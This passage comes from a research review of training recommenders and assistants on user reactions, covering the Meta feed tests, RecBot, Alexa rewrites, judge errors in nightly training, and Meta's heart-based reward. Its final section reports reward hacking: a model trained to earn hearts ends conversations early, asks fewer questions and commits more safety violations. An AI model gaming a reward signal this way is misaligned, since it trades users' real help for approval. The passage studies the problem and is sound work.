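| Interface clicks | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Consumption in new areas of interest | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The full system modestly reduced both kinds of complaint. For every 1,000 dislikes under the existing service, there would be about 973 under the new one.

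Better buttons alone did not significantly improve the feed, which improved only when the system also used people's feedback to remove, add and reorder posts. They preferred the new buttons, choosing them for 76% of their feedback over fixed options such as "spam".

The live test excluded typed and spoken remarks, so it provides no direct evidence about free dialogue. A button labelled "Fewer romantic comedies" specifies what the user objects to, but when a user says "Not another one of those", the system has to infer the objection and could get it wrong.

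Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely use feedback controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking. The average results may therefore understate the benefit to the few who do use them.

### Typed commands in a shopping feed

In *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested RecBot, a more conversational system that lets shoppers type commands into the homepage feed of a large Asian e-commerce platform. In one example from the live service, a shopper who sees short skirts asks for long ones for autumn, then asks for light blue, sets a budget of around 200 and rules out floral dresses. By the fourth round, RecBot has found a dress the shopper loves.

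RecBot divides the work between a parser and a planner. The parser is a language model that sorts each command into likes and dislikes and marks each one as strict, such as a price limit, or flexible, such as a preference for romantic films. It also keeps a record of earlier wishes, adding compatible new ones and replacing any that the shopper has contradicted.

The planner then chooses among four tools. A filter removes items that break a strict condition. A matcher scores the remaining items against the shopper's likes and past behaviour, while an "attenuator" calculates a penalty for items that resemble a flexible dislike. The last tool combines the two scores:

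$$s_{\text{final}}(i) = s_{\text{match}}(i) - \beta\,\text{sim}(i, D)$$

$D$ describes the shopper's dislikes, $\text{sim}$ measures how closely item $i$ resembles that description, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A flexible dislike therefore doesn't exclude an item. A floral dress that suits the shopper in every other way could still appear.

Tang and colleagues trained one smaller language model to do both jobs, using conversations between simulated shoppers and a version of RecBot running on GPT-4.1. In a simulated test with data from the shopping service Taobao, the trained version found the target item within five rounds in 38.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for the best existing method.

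The effects on real shoppers were much smaller than in the simulation, probably partly because every simulated shopper gave commands, while many real ones just browsed. Over a three-month A/B test, negative feedback fell by 0.71%. The variety of product categories that people clicked on rose by 1.44%, additions to shopping carts by 1.28% and the value of sales by 1.40%. Tang and colleagues give no margins of error for the live results. Still, the rise in sales makes it less likely that negative feedback fell because shoppers lost interest in the feed.

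Human reviewers also checked whether RecBot did what shoppers asked. In 88.9% of the cases they reviewed, the next set of recommendations fully met the shopper's command. The figure was 87.5% when a language model was used as the judge. These results are the best evidence that RecBot interpreted typed complaints correctly.

The results varied with how often people had previously complained. Negative feedback fell by 2.4% to 3.3% among groups with low to moderately high numbers of past complaints, and fell most among users with 20 to 49 complaints. It rose by 1.6% among users with 100 to 199. Tang and colleagues describe this group as chronically dissatisfied and hard to please with better recommendations alone. Another possibility is that these people use complaints to steer the feed, as Entree's users did, and that the command box gave them a better way to steer it.

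These group results are hard to compare with the overall fall of 0.71%. If both analyses covered the same people, the heaviest complainers would have to account for roughly half of all negative feedback. Also, in the group analysis, one side complained by choosing from a menu and the other by typing. Typing takes more effort, which could reduce complaints even if the recommendations stayed the same.

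### How Alexa learned from rephrasings

Live systems were learning from users' corrections well before they could hold open-ended conversations. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alexa learned from customers who rephrased a failed request. For example, a customer might say "play imagine dragons" after "play maj and dragons" failed. Other customers gave up after the first attempt, and Alexa could help them by applying corrections it had learned from those who rephrased.

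The method used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It grouped requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests, and counted how often each request followed another. A session counted as a failure if the customer ended it by telling Alexa to stop, or left after Alexa had failed to carry out the request. All other sessions counted as successes.

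These counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. For a failed request $s$, the method scores each possible replacement $t$ by

$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t) \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$$

The term $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability that someone who starts with $s$ says $t$ exactly $n$ requests later. Suppose 60% of people who say "play maj and dragons" next say "play imagine dragons", and the other 40% give up. If "play imagine dragons" works 90% of the time, it scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 as a replacement. If the original request never succeeds, it scores 0, so Alexa replaces it. The system stored such pairs in a table, updated daily, and left the model that interprets requests unchanged.

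In an A/B test on Alexa lasting more than two weeks, rewriting requests reduced the rate of failures by over 30%. Three months after the release, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved the customer's experience for every one that made it worse. This effect is much larger than those in the shopping and social media feeds, but the measures aren't comparable. The Alexa test covered only requests the system chose to rewrite, many of which had often failed before. A misheard band name also has a right answer, while a film recommendation doesn't.

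Some of the learned rewrites were wrong. One changed a request for Lil Wayne's album *Carter Five* to *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have been failing for a while, so people asked for something similar instead, and the method treated their second choice as a correction. The method would also wrongly count a session as a success if Alexa played the wrong song and the customer walked away without saying "stop".

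Once Alexa started rewriting requests, the rewrites affected the data it learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "play theme", a common mishearing that the system learned to change to "play team by lorde". Customers then stopped rephrasing, so "play theme" began to look like a successful request. The system would drop the rewrite as unnecessary, the failures would return, and the cycle would begin again.

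Treating every rewrite as something the customer had said caused the opposite problem. If Alexa wrongly changed "play la da dee" to "play lady", the failure would count against a request that had worked well. The 2022 system instead compares how often a request succeeds with and without the rewrite. It also gives a rewrite less credit if the customer follows it with a similar request. In nearly six weeks of live testing, the system had 22.7% to 31.2% fewer failures than the earlier version, depending on the language.

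### What a fall in complaints can mean

Random assignment rules out causes that affect both groups in an A/B test, such as a holiday. It doesn't establish whether the new system made better suggestions or made people less likely to complain about bad ones. The expected number of complaints is

$$C = N \times d \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of posts shown, $d$ is the share that the user doesn't want, and $r$ is the share of those unwanted posts that the user complains about. Suppose someone sees 1,000 posts, doesn't want 100 of them and complains about 5. A 2.74% fall in complaints could mean that the number of unwanted posts fell from 100 to about 97. It could also mean that the user still saw 100 unwanted posts but complained about 4.86% of them instead of 5%.

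Meta's results suggest that complaints fell because the suggestions improved. Both test groups had the same new buttons, but complaints fell only in the group whose feed responded to the buttons. People in that group also clicked on the interface more than users of the existing service, so they hadn't simply stopped interacting with it. However, Shape Your Feed can explain why it chose a post, which might make people more tolerant of the post.

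People may also stop complaining because it doesn't work. In 2022, Mozilla compared videos that YouTube users had rejected with those that YouTube recommended to them afterwards. Android Authority reported that none of YouTube's feedback controls prevented even half of the unwanted recommendations, and that some users had turned to private browsing or created new accounts. If such users stopped pressing "dislike", complaints would fall even though the recommendations had not improved.

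Mozilla avoids this problem by measuring what the service recommends after a complaint. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) took a similar measurement for Your Algorithm, an Instagram feature that lists a user's inferred interests and lets the user add or suppress them. A randomised test added a step that lowered the ranking of videos resembling a suppressed interest. Compared with Instagram's existing filter alone, 11.8% fewer suppressed interests reappeared in recommendations on the same day, and 24.0% fewer after 28 days. These figures don't depend on whether users kept complaining, although they do rely on matching videos to interests correctly.

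Effective filtering also makes later complaints harder to interpret. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *CONREC* that a Taobao user's next complaint concerned their most disliked category only 7% of the time, mainly because Taobao had already filtered out many of the items they would have complained about. A recommender that treated the lack of such complaints as a change in taste could start showing those items again, much as Alexa dropped a rewrite because it was working.

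A filter can also reduce complaints by removing too much. Chen and colleagues note that platforms often block a whole category after a few complaints, including items the user would have liked. Users can't complain about items they never see, so this mistake doesn't show up in complaint counts. The small rises in new interests at Meta and in product variety with RecBot suggest that neither system reduced complaints just by narrowing what people saw.

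Some services check complaints against other evidence. Users of the feed studied in *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reported too few outdated items for a reliable comparison between test groups, so each week for four weeks the researchers rated samples of what each group saw. They found that a new filter reduced outdated content, while dismissals fell by just 0.16%.

Questionnaires can reach people who never press a feedback button. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) describes a test on the video service Kuaishou, whose recommender learned from signs of dislike such as very short viewing times. Positive questionnaire responses rose by 1.06% and negative ones fell by 0.089%. On TikTok, the model in *USM* (2024) reduced dislikes by 2.57% and survey reports of inappropriate content by 2.06%. *Towards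 End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports less dissatisfaction in a week-long test. The last two systems learned from survey answers, so their survey results are a less independent check than the first system's.

Different measures of satisfaction can also conflict. Guo and colleagues studied users who had added interests, comparing recommended videos that matched those interests with other videos recommended to the same people. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others, but they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that likes and viewing time could lead to opposite conclusions about whether giving people what they asked for had worked.

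## When reactions are polite, vague or mistaken

A judge can understand every word of a user's reaction and still draw the wrong conclusion about the turn before it. The user may have been polite, sarcastic, angry about something else, or unaware that the task had failed. Some users also give false feedback on purpose, but this section covers errors from people who don't mean to mislead.

### Why reactions mislead

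Researchers have long disagreed about whether people are polite to computers. In a 1994 experiment by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer tutor more highly when they answered questions about it on the same machine (5.6 on average) than on another machine next door (4.5). *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 132 people, in which both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people behave socially towards technology only while it is new, which leaves open how they treat chatbots. The participants may instead have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both.

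*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that when users thanked a chatbot, they typically did so in their last message, so the thanks may mean no more than goodbye.

Sarcasm is hard to detect, even for fairly large models. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had Qwen3-32B write reactions of several kinds and then label them. The model labelled about half of its own sarcastic reactions and about half of its politely unhappy ones as approval. Some of these errors may come from how the reactions were written, since a sarcastic remark that looks sincere is a poor test. But users also write remarks like "Great, another romantic comedy", which a judge has to classify too.

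When an assistant fails, users stay silent much more often than they complain. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the model identified failures in 62,557. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. This is partly because 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, users still gave no overt sign of a problem in half of the failures.

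The most common invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly. Some of those users may have had what they needed, so the true number of failures is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. No user saw the new answers, so we can learn little about users from that last result.

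Users can be angry at something other than the system. When Zhou and colleagues had people play airline and shop customers, one complaint was "why can't you just waive the fees". An agent that correctly applies the airline's rules will draw such complaints, and if a judge counts them as failures, training on its scores will teach the agent to break the rules. A film recommender has the same problem when a user is annoyed that a suggested film costs extra.

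Users may not know whether the system did what they asked. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who had to find a restaurant's phone number and address, forgot to ask for the address, and still reported success. In other cases, the user can't check the answer when they receive it. A parent who asks whether a film is suitable for a six-year-old may thank the system for a confident "yes" and discover the mistake only while watching.

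### How a few misreadings spoil the lessons

Suppose a system learns by imitating the attempts that its judge accepts. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $t$ the share of successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the false-accept rate, which is the share of failures that it takes for successes. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

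If 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed and a judge recognises 60% of the successes, it accepts 120 good attempts. With a false-accept rate of 3%, it also accepts 24 of the 800 failures, so 83% of the lessons from accepted attempts are correct. With a false-accept rate of 16%, it accepts 128 failures, and only 48% of the lessons are correct.

The damage depends on how often the system succeeds in the first place:

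| Attempts that succeed | Correct lessons, 3% false accepts | Correct lessons, 16% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 16% |
| 20% | 83% | 48% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |

A judge that is good enough for a mature system can therefore be far too lenient for a new one, or for an old one that starts on a harder task. Reducing false accepts also tends to help more than recognising more successes. In the example where 48% of lessons are correct, recognising 90% of successes instead of 60% raises that share to 58%, while halving the false-accept rate raises it to 65%.

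### When noise only slows learning

Even the 48% is an improvement on the system's own record, since only 20% of its attempts succeeded. A model that imitated those lessons should on average get better. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same request. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one 0, successes earn $t$ on average and failures earn $f$. The direction of learning then depends on the difference

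$$J = t - f$$

When $J$ is positive, training makes successes more likely, and noise mostly slows it down. When $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, training makes failures more likely. In the example, $J$ is 0.57 with the better judge and 0.44 with the worse one, so training should work with either. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

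*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that some models can learn despite many wrong rewards, though this tolerance varies. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Another collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones at the same value of $J$.

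The analysis by Rad and colleagues assumes that feedback errors depend only on whether a response is right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors do much more damage when they depend on a feature the model can learn to produce. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault.

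If users give up politely after one kind of failure and complain loudly after another, a judge that counts thanks as a sign of success will repeatedly reward the first kind. Good average accuracy also offers little protection when a system learns from only two or three reactions a day, because a single false accept can then be most of its training data.

### Nightly training with different judges

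Kongsilp tested what happens when such errors accumulate. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts to keep as lessons. Each night, the program trained the model on those lessons and recent ones from earlier days, changing only a small adapter. The 127 runs lasted from 14 days to a year.

Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, in a simulated shop called WebShop. The model read a request, searched 1,000 products and had 15 steps to buy one. WebShop scored each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the request, and Kongsilp counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. Regular exams gave the model an average score out of 100 on 50 tasks it never trained on.

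The first experiment compared four judges, with five runs for each. One of the self-judging runs crashed early, so its average covers four.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, with no words to misread | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The model's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
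| Self-judgment with the reaction | The same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | – | 14.2 |

The top row is an upper bound, because no deployed assistant has access to the true outcome of every task. With the stated verdict, no failure was counted as a success, but this user gave clear praise only for perfect purchases, and each run had at most seven lessons in two weeks. Three of the stated-verdict runs reached 54 to 61, and two stayed at 14 to 19.

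The self-judging models improved at first, averaging 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 all of these runs had fallen below their day-7 scores. In five year-long runs, models that judged themselves using the user's words peaked at about 52 around day 6 and averaged 5 at the end, with three at zero. A model that learned from true outcomes ended the year at 61. Scores fell with all four adapter designs Kongsilp tried, including three meant to protect earlier learning.

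The model learned only a narrow skill, which was to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A run that "collapsed" had learned not to buy. A model might take longer to learn which films suit a person, and might also retain that knowledge for longer.

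### A separate reader of reactions

Instead of having the shopping model judge itself, Kongsilp used a second small model that read the user's request, next move and words, but was not shown what the shopping model had done. The nightly training did not change this second model, so its ratings could not become more lenient as the shopping model trained. It gave each attempt one of five ratings: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for one part wrong, 0 for wrong, and "null" for unclear. Training used the attempts rated 100 or 80, with an 80 counting half as much. A 20 or a 0 led to one retry, and attempts rated null were not used for training.

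Kongsilp built three versions. Version 1 learned from about 40,000 real chat reactions with satisfaction labels, plus some silent and non-committal ones. It gave the highest score to warm thanks for a failed attempt. This did no harm at first because the simulated user in that experiment reacted to each outcome with a fixed type of plain sentence. Four of the five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, from at most seven lessons each.

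Version 2 was meant to handle harder cases. Qwen3-32B labelled about 111,000 reactions from six public datasets, including film conversations from ReDial, and wrote several thousand more that were sarcastic, grudging or politely unhappy. The reader learned to reproduce Qwen3-32B's labels. Kongsilp then set a confidence threshold so that the reader approved at most 3% of the reactions Qwen3-32B had labelled negative.

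That figure did not hold for a new user. The next simulated user behaved more like a person and sometimes gave up politely, moved on without comment or answered vaguely. Three of the five runs with version 2 fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of the three had learned from at least one and at most three polite give-ups. In one of these give-ups, the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader scored this 100, with a confidence of 0.92. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 of the runs with true outcomes.

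The design of the simulated user helps explain why so few errors did so much harm. The user gave up half the time when the model bought nothing, 10% of the time when it bought a wrong product, and never when it bought a good one. The misread reactions therefore mostly rewarded failing to buy. After the collapse, the model almost always failed, so nearly all the examples it later learned from were failures too.

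Version 3 first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, hedging, reluctant acceptance, silence and thanks for the effort do not count as clear verdicts. Kongsilp compared versions 2 and 3 on 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs.

| Reactions read as approval | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints | 15.8% | 1.0% |
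| Everything except praise and acceptance | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Plain acceptance, such as "ok, thanks" | 70% | 59% |

Version 3 missed about a sixth of the plain acceptances that version 2 recognised, but made 94% fewer of the most dangerous errors. By the Bayes calculation, this is a very good trade-off. However, the comparison is biased towards version 3, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the give-up quoted above.

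In the new runs, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, against 63 with true outcomes. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they were at about the level of self-judgment.

Over the 60 days, only 2% to 10% of the models' lessons were wrong, meaning they came from failed attempts. But the models gained about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when they learned from true outcomes, and they learned from only 10% to 13% of their own good attempts.

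Kongsilp does not identify the cause of the decline and doubts that scarcity alone explains it, since runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and kept their gains. But those runs ended on day 14, when the version 3 runs were also doing well. Repetition is one possible cause. Each night's training included the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at two new lessons a day, each lesson was reused for about three weeks, compared with about two days when lessons were plentiful. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test whether scarcity caused the decline.

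### Customers who thanked the agent for failing

The shopper in WebShop always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days. Their attempts were judged either by version 3 of the reader or from the true outcome.

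When the reader was the judge, 80% of the lessons were failures. Customers had thanked the agent after it used the wrong payment method, broke a rule or left something undone. The reader correctly took their thanks as sincere, but the customers wrongly believed the agent had done its job.

The table gives the share of exam tasks that the larger model completed on the first and last day, averaged over three runs.

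| Tasks | True outcome | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail (practised) | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (not practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

Measurements taken before the training may explain why the airline score collapsed. On retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. On airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, which makes $J$ about −0.24. By the rule Rad and colleagues derived, a judge like that trains a model to fail. The signal may be reversed partly because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and a correct refusal is unlikely to please customers.

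The smaller model learned from about two conversations a day and did not lose its airline or retail skills. Using the true outcome did not fully solve the problem, because the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the larger model's correct lessons came from airline tasks, and it seems to have specialised in them. The exams were small, and Kongsilp did not test a model without the training on this benchmark for comparison, so changes of less than about 10 points mean little.

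### How much the failed lessons explain

Kongsilp pooled the 97 two-week WebShop runs that had learned from at least one attempt. A run's final score tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the attempts it had learned from. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

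This is partly circular, because worse lessons lower a model's score, but a model that has collapsed also produces only failures, which make its lessons worse. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failed lessons was only weakly related to the result.

The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one never learned anything and scored 6.

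The study has other limits. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the WebShop user and set how often it gave up politely. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers can be far more polite than people, so real users might cause fewer errors of this kind and more of other kinds. The models were very small, and a larger one might judge its own work better. Most comparisons had only three to five runs per judge. With every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a retry after a rejected attempt. This added a second kind of training, which may account for some of the gap between those judges and the true outcome.

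### Abstaining

The simplest defence is to learn only from reactions whose meaning is clear. The main drawback is that clear reactions are scarce, and interpreting reactions better can only partly make up for this. Kongsilp's realistic user praised or accepted a perfect purchase 60% of the time and otherwise said nothing or moved on. A system that waits for a clear verdict learns nothing from the other 40%, even if it never misreads a reaction.

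Abstaining when a reaction is unclear also means that the system learns mainly from users who say plainly what they think, and from tasks that prompt them to do so. If people comment on comedies more than on documentaries, the recommender will mostly learn about comedies.

As a precaution, Kongsilp tried collecting at least five new lessons before each version 2 training session, and gave long attempts no extra weight. Two of five runs still collapsed, compared with three before.

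A system can be strict about what it counts as approval and still use complaints. In WebShop, wrongly rejecting an attempt led to one retry, while wrongly accepting one could ruin the run. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the view that user feedback is too noisy to be useful, citing complaints that helped a model repair a specific fault. Unlike "thanks", a complaint such as "You forgot that I'm vegan" gives the system something to check its answer against.

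### Asking only when unsure

Another remedy is to ask the user whether the dialogue succeeded. Su and colleagues did this for a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge, and limited the questions to calls where the system's prediction of success was uncertain. The system learned its reward and its policy at the same time, from live calls by paid crowd workers.

After each call, a neural network condensed the dialogue into a list of 64 numbers, $d$. A Gaussian process then estimated the probability that the call had succeeded. This is a statistical method that predicts a value from similar past cases and also measures its own uncertainty, which grows when there are few such cases. The similarity of two dialogues was

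$$k(d, d') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d - d' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

where $p$ sets how widely the estimates can vary and $l$ how quickly similarity fades with distance. Su and colleagues added a noise term, which allows for the chance that any single rating is wrong. If nine similar calls succeeded and the tenth caller reported a failure, the estimate for the next such call falls only a little.

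The system asked "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" when the estimated probability of success was between 15% and 85%. Outside that range, it relied on its own estimate. A successful dialogue scored 20 points, a failed one scored none, and each turn subtracted 1 point.

Su and colleagues compared this with a system that asked after every call and treated every answer as correct. The two systems performed about equally well up to the 500th training call. Between the 500th and 850th calls, callers reported success in 90.9% of dialogues with the uncertainty model and 87.1% with the other system. The uncertainty model asked about 150 times over the 850 calls.

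A third system learned only from calls in which the caller's rating agreed with an objective check of the assigned task. It needed about 700 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones, and its success rate was 85.0%, compared with about 90% for the others. Real services could not use this check because they don't know in advance what a caller wants.

The results also illustrate how much an easy task can raise a judge's apparent accuracy. Among the calls it did not ask about, the reward model missed 48% of the failures that callers reported. Even so, 95% of the calls it counted as successes were real successes, because about 90% of all the calls in this group had gone well. If the system had succeeded only 20% of the time, with the same error rates, only about a third of the calls counted as successes would have been real ones.

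The noise term works for careless mistakes, which vary from caller to caller. It helps little if most callers politely report success after the same kind of failure, because similar cases then contain the same error. The experiment also measured success by the callers' own ratings, so it could not detect failures they had overlooked.

Crowd workers answer questions because they are paid to. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A film recommender that asked a direct question in one in six conversations would probably get more answers than that, but it would annoy some people, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't.

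### Checking what the user could know

Reading reactions more accurately, abstaining and asking the user all fail when users are wrong about the outcome. Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and elsewhere combining reactions with outcomes the system can verify. A service can also make more results visible to users. An airline agent that shows the customer the changed booking before asking "Is that right?" would get a more informed answer than one that just reports success.

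Users' later actions offer another check on their reactions. A shopper may politely end the conversation without buying anything, and a customer who thanked the agent for the wrong item may return it the next week. Kongsilp proposes training models to predict such actions and learn from what follows. However, these actions come late and can be ambiguous. For example, a user may stop watching a well-chosen film because the phone rang.

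Automatic checks also make mistakes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged most of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. Some of those people will have missed an error, as Kongsilp's customers did. In other cases the check was probably too strict, because it accepted only one final state of the database, while a customer's problem can have several acceptable solutions. The study's questionnaire separated "the task failed" from "the rules did not allow it", which would let a judge excuse an agent for refusing when it had to.

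## When the system learns to please

Training on users' reactions can make a system worse even if the judge reads every reaction correctly. Training makes the kinds of responses users approve of more common, and users sometimes approve of responses that do them no good. In Kongsilp's last experiment, for example, customers thanked an agent that had failed them. Users also have little to complain about when a system avoids the hard part of a request.

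Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The invented recommender that scored more for compliments than for useful questions was one example, and a chatbot that sought the praise users give it for complying when it shouldn't would be another. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have all run into this problem while training on real users' reactions.

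### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the assistant Meta AI can attach a heart emoji to a response, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to learn from, easy to interpret, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

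To test the last of these, they checked which new users were still active in the second week. The table shows how the odds of staying changed when a reaction was 10 percentage points more frequent on a user's first day.

| Reaction | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

A thumbs-down predicted leaving almost as strongly as a heart predicted staying. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link with staying and because the responses that received them tended to be encouraging. Since this choice ignored thumbs-downs, a response that had angered the user got the same label in the training data as one that had drawn no reaction.

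The link between hearts and staying is also weak evidence that earning more hearts would keep more users. The analysis allowed for first-day use of the assistant, but people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a response would receive one. They then used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. Meta had measured in live tests how much each version changed the rate at which responses received hearts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those changes. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions to raise this score, so the correlation doesn't establish how well the score predicts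 hearts once a model is trained on it.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to protect them.

### More hearts and more farewells

Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' preferences. The heart reward was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

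| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1.28 hearts per thousand responses instead of 1. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated prompts from the same user as independent.

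The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of responses, and under its training formula, a score gap of 0.25 gives the more helpful response about a 56% chance of being preferred. The loss was therefore real but moderate. Safety violations rose by a similar amount at both weights.

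The farewells came from the training data. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained model began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. At the higher weight, it sometimes answered each of a series of unclear messages with a goodbye.

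Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but more than half of the increase in the use of "bye" had already appeared at the lower one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without a heart reward. That would be a serious loss in a film recommender, which relies on questions to find out what the user wants. Users might also give a heart to a message like "Have a magical movie night!" even if the system hasn't helped them find a film.

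The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The live test measured how often people gave hearts, so it offers no direct evidence that anyone received better help.

### Mixed rewards and limits on drift

Meta's training already included two common safeguards. One was a mixture of rewards, but each reward applied only to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model therefore never scored the responses that the heart model was rewarding, so it didn't penalize needless goodbyes in them.

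Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule but did not test it. Training would maximise the heart score $L$ only among responses whose helpfulness score $H$ reached a minimum $h$:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[L(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x, y) \ge h$$

In a weighted sum, enough charm can make up for any loss of helpfulness, but under this rule it can't make up for helpfulness below the minimum. Among responses that reach the minimum, training would still favour the most charming over the most helpful. The rule also depends on the helpfulness model detecting needless goodbyes.

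The second safeguard was a penalty on drift, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original one. This penalty takes no account of whether a change is harmful. If responses are sorted only by whether they contain "bye", the rise from 0.72% to 2.8% has a divergence of

$$0.028 \ln\frac{0.028}{0.0072} + 0.972 \ln\frac{0.972}{0.9928} \approx 0.017$$

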